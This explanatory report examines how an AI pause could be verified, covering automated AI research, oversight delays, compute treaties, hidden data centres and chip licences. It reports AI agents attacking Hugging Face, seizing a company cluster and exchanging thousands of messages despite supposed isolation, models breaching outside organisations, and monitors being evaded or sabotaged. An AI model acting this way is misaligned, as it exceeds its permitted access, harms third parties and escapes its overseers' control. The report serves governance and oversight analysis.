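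The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

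Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement is therefore not evidence that the speedup was far below two.

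This difference of a few hundredths matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If the threshold had carried a legal duty to stop, Anthropic could have kept working for almost four months while believing in good faith that it was just below the threshold.

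Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered nearly useless for judging the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it.

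The Indian Express reported that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. They are compatible with development moving only twice as fast, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the pace of the whole project. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, the project would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The unchanged part might include waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run.

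For now, people at Anthropic direct the research. Staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers and much less from AI working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

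Forecasts of when that will change differ by years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. Todd's curve covers only a short period of very fast growth, when the company was also learning how to use its agents, so a modest change in the trend would change his dates substantially.

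### How to tell whether people still follow the work

The share of code and research that AI systems produce measures how much of the work they do. A regulator also needs to know how much of that work people understand, which can stay high if they review it carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, including the split of research spending between computing and staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them.

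How researchers spend their time is the most relevant of these to a pause. Suppose staff at Kestrel, the fictional developer, spent 12 hours a week last year checking code and experimental results, and now spend four. If Kestrel's output has tripled since then, each piece of work gets a ninth of the checking time it used to get. Yet Kestrel could truthfully report that people reviewed all its agents' work in both years.

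People may also get worse at reviewing AI work. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers. They said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones, and many feared losing the ability to write and critique code. Those fears don't prove that anyone's skills had declined, but a company that hires engineers who have never trained a model without agents may find that few of them can tell when the agents are doing something unusual.

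A more direct measure of oversight is how long a company takes to find out what its agents have done. In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to find out. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, its agents took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to Fist and Khan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
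| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their accounts |

OpenAI identified the attackers nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim made it public. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute, eight hours a day, would need at least 146 working days to read them all. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

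An honest company can report that it is complying with a pause when it isn't. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI on 10 July to keep its agents off outside networks, and had asked four days later whether it had complied, OpenAI would have mistakenly said yes. Penalties for lying would not have helped, because nobody at the company would have been lying. And if agents could start or continue a training run without the company's knowledge, a regulator who relied on the company's reports would not find out before the company did.

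Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came about three months or more after the earliest test, but Anthropic may have noticed the breaches sooner, because a company may investigate for weeks before publishing.

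A regulator could measure this delay before any accident happens. It could arrange with a few executives to plant harmless jobs that look like breaches, without telling the monitoring team, and record how long the team takes to find them. A developer that found 18 out of 20 within a day would deserve more trust when it says that a run has stopped than one that found five in a month. The regulator would have to vary the jobs, or the developer would learn to catch the planted ones but few real breaches.

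Detection may slow as models improve. OpenAI's November proposal relies on monitorability, but the company has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A more capable model may take the same step while writing down less of its reasoning, which leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with less evidence. Other monitors can still examine the model's actions, such as the files it opens and the connections it makes, but by then the model may already have done the harm.

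### Whether automated research is the threshold that matters most

Fist and Khan warn that automated AI research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive much later, while also reducing human oversight. They can't rule out that jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos could happen every week, or even every day. That pace would be hardest on defenders in biology, because people can't manufacture protective equipment or build safeguards around laboratories in a week.

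Amodei gave a nearer date in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents with the wrong aims could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such agents would be dangerous whether or not they could build their own successors.

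So the third step of the argument is too strong. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, and five days later claimed to have automated only the work of an intern. The model had crossed one of the highest thresholds any developer had written down, while people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and often had to help the agents. If a pause had been ordered on that ground, the experts it relied on would still have been there. The same could happen with biological weapons, where a model might become dangerous because it knows laboratory methods well, without ever running an AI experiment.

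Automation might also progress without producing an explosion in capability. Fist and Khan list several possible obstacles: compute for experiments could run short, research effort could bring diminishing returns, data could run short, and skills learned in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But its understanding of them changed several times with new information, and it says it isn't confident in that assessment.

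The argument is therefore strongest if a government delays a pause until AI does most of the research. A government that acted on cyber or biological thresholds would probably act earlier and have more human help. But these thresholds are linked to automation, because general improvements tend to raise a model's abilities in several fields at once. The next model to cross a biological threshold may come from a company where agents do twice as much of the research as they do now.

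### Checking a ban on AI research

Some proposals would pause research on AI methods as well as training, to prevent a leap in capability when the pause ends. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

Inspectors would have trouble finding the research from its equipment alone. Scher cites an estimate that developers created around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 3.6 days to do that much computation. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers do need larger experiments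 to learn whether an idea works at scale, and those are easier to notice.

Researchers are scarcer than small clusters. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number relevant to frontier development, although the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. An authority could keep a register of these researchers and regularly interview each one about their work since the ban began. If pairs of inspectors interviewed 20,000 people twice a year, and each pair completed 180 interviews a year, the authority would need about 450 inspectors, which a large agency could manage.

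Researchers write down their ideas and results, so inspectors with a warrant could check interviews against those records. Scher also suggests regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets member states demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, though none has yet done so. Criminal penalties would deter many people from attempting frontier research. Scher's informal guess is that they would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

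Relying on insiders to report a secret project depends on the research needing many skilled people, and automation removes that need. Suppose each person on the project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If ten people could do the same work with agents, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. Those ten would probably be the most committed or best-paid members of the original group, which would lower the chance further.

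Interviews would become less useful even if everyone told the truth. A researcher who asked an agent to make a permitted model cheaper to run might not know that the agent had invented a new training method in the process. The five signatories could then sincerely but wrongly confirm that their company had done no forbidden research. Inspectors would also have no reason to register someone who had never worked in AI but had obtained a capable model and a few chips.

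Scher thinks automation would help inspectors as well as hinder them. AI systems are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly the smaller systems that run on consumer hardware. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Inspectors could require a company to keep everything its agents wrote, while they can't demand a record of an engineer's every thought. They could also give a copy of an agent the same task again and see what it does. These methods work only on agents that inspectors know about, so automation would make declared companies easier to check and secret projects harder.

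Scher's 28 measures include preventing anyone from developing AI systems that can do AI research and preventing such systems from spreading. Both are easier before the systems exist. An authority that expects to verify a research ban by interviewing researchers has a reason to start the ban while they still do the work themselves.

### A waiting period before a new model does research

Amodei's remedy is milder. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. He called this an experiment and said the period may grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants Congress to require a much longer period, 60 to 90 days, of every frontier developer. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor,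 which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

Requiring a wait before each new AI model can help build the next would slow a fast development loop much more than a slow one. A 14-day wait would add little to a six-month development cycle. But even if development took no time, a company could complete at most about 26 generations a year under a 14-day rule, and about four under a 90-day rule. Without a wait, a fully automated company would be limited only by its computers.

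Anthropic's present pace is somewhere in between. METR found that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Under a 90-day rule covering all three, Anthropic could have started using the July model for capability research by 29 October at the latest, but would almost certainly still have been waiting to use the other two. Under the 14-day rule, it could have used each model two weeks after training ended.

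The wait also gives people time to study the new model, but 14 days isn't much. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack, so a company that took as long to notice a problem would have five days left to understand it before the model began work on its successor. METR's review of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication, so a study of that depth would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A qualified agency could extend the legal period, so evaluators who needed longer could ask it for more time.

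Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks that even the longer periods are "too fast". Common Dreams quotes his objection that Amodei's proposals would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. He is right that a waiting period doesn't forbid this, since a company could leave a model idle for 90 days and then hand the entire next development cycle to it. The waiting period would also need a rule that people approve each stage, and the value of that rule would depend on how well those people understood what they were approving.

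Developers could also avoid the wait by taking small steps. If the law covered only models at least 1.5 times as capable as the previous one, a company could make its models about twice as capable through four successive releases, each a 1.2-fold improvement, without waiting. The law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that went through the wait.

The exemption for safety work is harder to fix. Suppose Kestrel asks its new model to find out why some training runs teach models to cheat. This is plainly safety research. But a model that can no longer earn rewards by cheating has to learn the task, so the fix would probably make Kestrel's next model more capable as well as more honest. Or suppose the new model invents a monitor that needs half as many chips, and Kestrel could use the freed chips for training. Some security work is easier to separate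 from capability work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its pretraining delay, and such repairs don't directly improve a model.

Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge this, but doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions its writer gives his own coding agents. One of those agents twice did something he had forbidden in capital letters. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic can block access to a model in software, though outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

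A rule about where the model's work can be used would be easier to check than a rule about its purpose. During the wait, the company could keep everything the new model produces out of the next model's code and data unless an evaluator approved it. The evaluator would compare two sets of records and seldom need to ask what anyone intended. Scher's list includes a measure that would help, in which researchers register plans for sensitive work and have them reviewed before they begin. Even so, a researcher who has read the model's explanation of a better training method may remember it and write the method herself a month later.

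Putting an agency in charge of exemptions would create a different weakness, because the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, argues Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning officials. The agency could make the wait meaningless by approving every exemption, or leave a dangerous model easier to steal by delaying urgent security repairs. Publishing the exemptions after a few months, with sensitive details removed, would let outsiders see whether the agency had been too lenient or too slow.

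### What people still control

People mostly don't need to understand AI development to shut it down completely, although the first step of the argument assumes that they must understand it to stop it. No matter how much of the research Claude leads, it does that work on computers that a person can turn off. Technicians can disconnect a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing, and executives can refuse to pay for chips. People also own the buildings and supply the electricity.

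The July incident weakens this reply somewhat, because OpenAI's agents took over one of its computing clusters before anyone there noticed. OpenAI regained control once it knew. People who can shut the systems off are therefore useful only if someone detects the problem and tells them.

A selective pause requires far more understanding than a total one. After the July incident, OpenAI decided workload by workload what could resume. A regulator who wanted to stop one model while keeping hospitals' software running would have to make the same kind of distinction. If nobody could tell which jobs belonged to the forbidden model, the regulator would have to stop all of them or none. Automation would thus make each order more disruptive to obey and officials more reluctant to issue one. It would also make a pause harder to end, because somebody has to judge whether the developer has fixed the fault.

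AI tools could give human overseers some of the understanding they lack. Suppose Kestrel's agents start 100,000 jobs a week and 20 of them break a pause order. At 15 minutes a job, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or about 670 staff working full time. An AI monitor that catches 95 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 19 real breaches and about 1,000 permitted jobs. Seven people could check those in a week. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be real, so the reviewers would need enough skill and patience to avoid dismissing real breaches as false alarms.

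Some evidence suggests that AI can also help improve oversight methods. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open AI safety problem and improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The result covers only one problem, and Anthropic ran the comparison on its own models, but it suggests that automation could speed up safety research as well as the dangerous parts of AI development.

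These monitors must themselves be trustworthy. Scher proposes that AI review all research code at declared companies. The reviewer would report only what bears on compliance, to protect trade secrets. He adds that inspectors would need to confirm that the review always happens, that nobody can trick the reviewing model, and that the model isn't sabotaging the checks. The 95 per cent in the Kestrel example depends on the monitor's mistakes being random. If the same model writes and reviews a forbidden job, it may miss every breach of a certain kind. METR has already relied on Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. A regulator could reduce the risk by using another developer's model, or an older one that people have studied for longer, and by having its own staff check a random sample of the jobs the monitor passed.

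## Can chips and data centres reveal forbidden training?

A training run needs chips and electricity whether people or AI agents design it. Inspectors can count chips without understanding the code that runs on them, so plans for an international pause rely largely on checking compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours compute because an authority can measure it objectively.

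Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Large clusters are also hard to overlook because they use so much electricity. One Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them, with their cooling and other equipment, need about 10 megawatts (MW).

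In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) base a draft treaty on these facts. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty limits compute.

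| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

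The draft also requires any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to humanity's survival, compare the checks in eight such proposals. They divide the inspectors' job into three tasks and ask how well each would still work if dangerous models came to need less compute.

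| Task | Main tools | Effect of dangerous models needing less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep declared sites within the rules | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network readings, repeat runs of declared work | Costs rise, but the tools still work |
| Track new chips | Factory inspections, a register of chips, approval for transfers | The tools work until small secret factories can make useful chips |
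| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, sales records, informants | The tools stop working |

### Telling training from inference at a declared site

The MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing models, so inspectors at a declared site have to distinguish inference from training. The best physical clue is the traffic between chips. During pretraining, the chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. If a model has 160 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, one full exchange is 320 gigabytes, while a written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. The exchange takes about six seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but seven hours over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second.

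Inspectors could therefore leave fast cables within small groups of chips, so that each group can run a model, and allow only slow cables between groups. Scher and colleagues say that, with the training methods of 2025, slow cables effectively restrict chips to inference. Slow cables are less effective against reinforcement learning, because it resembles inference.

For such cases, the draft relies on inspectors repeating some of the work. The operator declares each job and keeps enough of a record for inspectors to run it again and compare the results. If one declaration in 100 is false, inspectors who repeat 300 jobs chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. But they can't repeat a job that the operator never declared. To find undeclared jobs, they have to compare the total work declared with what the chips could have done and with the power the site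 used.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Much of this equipment would also suit data centres. In their preliminary grades, Barnett and colleagues place regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres among the tools with no technical hurdle. They rate software-only monitoring much lower and warn that it may be easier to subvert.

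If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and prove that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this first task solvable because someone can always cut the power to a known building. That is true, but a government might hesitate because, as Barnett points out, switching off the chips also ends the economic benefits of inference. If hospitals and banks depended on the site, officials would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence and leave it running.

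Military and intelligence sites are even harder to check. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably refuse to sign without this concession, but a rival would suspect these sites of hiding a forbidden training run.

### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors can follow new AI chips from the start because so few factories make them. Under the MIRI draft, they would register each chip during fabrication and follow it through testing, packaging and installation at a declared site. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

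The factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones and other products, but inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and the circuits that multiply grids of numbers. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to tracking shipments or detecting the construction of new factories. Inspecting the factories would take significant effort.

They also describe a simpler alternative, in which every country stops making AI chips. Rivals could check this from satellite images and electricity use, without examining anyone's workloads. But the world would lose a lot of useful work that those chips could have done, and the chips already sold would remain.

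A secret chip factory isn't a pressing worry, because making frontier chips takes some of the most complex equipment in industry. If older and simpler chips became good enough to train dangerous models, a small secret factory might become possible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Tracking new chips doesn't reveal where the old ones went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Once tracking works, though, a hidden stockpile can no longer grow, so inspectors mainly have to find chips hidden before the treaty. Those chips will also wear out, usually within a few years.

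### Why hidden data centres are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if their owners don't try to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

The difference is mostly in the cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a tower beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

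Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. A pair of inspectors checking 200 sites a year could cover a meaningful share of the larger sites, and 150 pairs could visit all 30,000. But millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre, and visiting a million of them in a year would take 5,000 pairs. An owner could also avoid the electricity records by generating power on site.

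Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, show how much is missing from public sources. As Koopmanschap and Barten report them:

- Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.
- It traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them.
- It identified facilities that house 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips.
- Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

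The 15 per cent figure overstates the problem, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest facilities and used only public information. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. But even a million chips would fill 100 data centres of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

The 10,000-chip limit rests on thin evidence from one open-source program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample had only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues give similar figures: clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, 10,000 is probably fairly easy,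 1,000 is unclear, and below 100 it may become quite difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, ordinary consumer chips, and how America and China would check each other's inspections.

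That last omission matters because a government looking for chips at home has much better tools than a foreign one. It can demand sales records, question the technicians who installed the cooling, and search buildings. It could probably find many private clusters with far fewer than 10,000 chips. The detection limit is most worrying when a government is hiding its own chips, because the police and tax officials who could find them work for that government.

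### How better training methods shrink the target

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips is dangerous depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, so 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Suppose the forbidden model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between seven and eight times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 as cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The hidden site would need about four years to train it, and someone might well discover or report the site in that time.

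Algorithmic progress shortens the run. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold saving each year.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 40,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 13,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 months | 4,400 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 weeks | 1,500 |
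| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 18 days | 490 |

A secret project that waited two years and then trained for five months would finish well before one that started immediately and took four years. The absence of a hidden run today therefore gives inspectors little reason to think there won't be one next year.

Threefold a year is the slow end of the range Barnett cites, which extends to 60-fold. After about 15 months of progress at the slow rate, 10,000 hidden chips could complete the run within a year. At the fast rate, four months would be enough, and governments might easily take longer than that to negotiate the text of a treaty.

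Progress can come in jumps, which give less warning than a steady rate would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would shorten the four-year run to less than seven months, and regulators might not know about it if its discoverers kept it secret.

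The example assumes the hidden team gets each improvement as soon as anyone makes it. If companies kept their methods secret, or a pause slowed research, the team would have to make its own discoveries. It would also have to repair its chips without buying new ones. The table is therefore closer to a worst case for the threefold rate than to a forecast.

### What follows for the limits in the MIRI draft

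On the same assumptions, 100 H100s could break the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months. Scher and colleagues estimate 117 days, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed. A cluster of 100 chips would be a hundredth of the size that satellites reliably find, so governments would have to enforce this cap mainly through sales records, inspections and informants.

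A breach of the cap wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues note in their 2026 conference version that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A secret model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and similar methods would probably be weaker. The cap is 500 times lower than the run in the earlier example, and they set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins. That margin would last between five and six years if methods improved threefold a year, and about 18 months if they improved 60-fold a year.

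A higher cap would be easier to check but would allow more training. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would need about eight years to reach that amount, so for now, anyone trying to break the ban within a few years would need a site large enough for satellites to see. But the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the ban and need only a licence, so these proposals depend more on an official judging correctly whether the model is safe.

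Counting chips alone can't enforce the limit of 10²² FLOP. An owner may keep 16 H100s without declaring them, and these could reach the limit in about 18 days, or one week on MIRI's assumptions. Scher and colleagues accept this and are mainly concerned with the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold the same 16 chips would need about five years to reach, or two on MIRI's assumptions.

The limit on further training of existing models looks weaker. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights are public. Someone could download one of these models and train it past the legal limit without owning an illegal cluster. Memory would be an obstacle, since Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, and 16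 H100s hold only slightly more. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might need to fall to eight chips, which would double the training time but force inspectors to look for even smaller sites.

The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. Under the draft's search plan, clusters of more than 10,000 chips should be found on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take two years. If progress is threefold each year, 11 chips could by then do what 100 did at the start.

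An authority could lower the limits as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide when. If a new model matched an older one's results with half the compute, the authority would know roughly how far to lower the limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limit. But each reduction would extend the rules to smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

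The cluster limit also can't keep falling for long. If it started at 16 chips, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years if it fell threefold a year, or in eight months if it fell 60-fold a year. After that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. They therefore also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without those restrictions, they expect any verification scheme that isn't draconian to work for only a few years.

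### Training across many small sites

The calculations so far assume that a secret developer keeps its chips in one building. In distributed training, chips at several sites work on the same model over ordinary internet connections. Each site trains its own copy for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed, and the sites average the results. Because the sites exchange less data, and less often, they don't need the fast links of a data centre.

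Rahman, who also works at MIRI, tested his colleagues' draft against this method. In his simulation, a well-funded developer could exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by using clusters each too small to require registration, although much larger runs became far less efficient. The simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so its results for the largest runs are less certain.

The draft would already ban such a project, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. The problem is finding the sites and proving they belong together. Rahman therefore recommends requiring owners to register any cluster that exceeds a set limit on either memory or speed. Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so a limit on speed alone would let an owner assemble enough memory for a large model without registering. A memory limit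 would force the developer to use smaller models or many more sites.

A developer could hide a large training run by splitting it between several cloud companies. Each company would see only a modest customer, so they would have to share records to notice the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to money laundering, in which people split a large payment into sums too small for a bank to report. The paper also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

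Mueller's objection is strong against a scheme that looks only for large buildings but weaker against one that tracks chips, because a distributed run needs at least as many chips as a run in one place. Somebody has to buy or rent the chips, house them and maintain them. Using more sites also means more leases and more people who might reveal the run. Investigators could trace payments, and internet companies could look for regular transfers of data between sites, although Barnett warns that a competent developer might disguise those transfers.

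Distributed training also weakens the test for declared sites. If developers can train over slow connections, slow cables no longer guarantee that a group of chips is only running existing models, so inspectors have to rely more on rerunning declared jobs. The MIRI draft would restrict research into distributed training methods, but researchers at Google and elsewhere have already published several.

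## Could the hardware itself enforce a pause?

Inspectors who watch declared chips still have to notice a breach before anyone can stop it. They would have less to watch for if the chips could not do forbidden work, or could run only with official permission. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that people can stop AI but need to target the chips.

| Control | Status in late 2026 | Main way around it |
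|---|---|---|
| Licence that the owner must renew | Design that could use security hardware already in some chips | Break the licence check |
| Built-in connection limit | Design, though Nvidia has sold chips with slower links | Train with less frequent exchanges |
| Remote shut-off | Cloud companies can cut off customers, but a shut-off on the chip is a design | Disconnect the chip first |
| One model etched into the chip | Working chip for a small model | Add small adapters |
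| Chip that accepts only approved models | Design | Steal the approval key or break the check |

### Licences, connection limits and remote shut-off

A renewable licence would work rather like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and the licensing authority's public key, which lets the chip check the authority's signature but not forge it.
2. The chip counts the work it has done since its last licence.
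3. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number. The owner sends this number and the chip's identity to the authority.
4. The authority signs a licence for that chip and number only, so the owner can't copy it to another chip or stockpile licences.
5. The chip checks the signature and resets its counter. Without a valid licence, it stops or runs very slowly.

To order a pause, the authority would stop renewing licences. If each licence covered 30 days of work and the expiry dates were evenly spread, half of the 60,000 chips at Kestrel, the fictional developer, would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. With daily licences, all of them would stop by the next day, but a day-long fault at the authority could disable hospitals' AI systems too.

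The quickest way to introduce such licences would be to have firmware, the low-level software in a chip, check for them. But an attacker who defeated that single check could unlock the chip. A more secure design would put thousands of small security blocks in each new chip, each of which would check for a licence separately.

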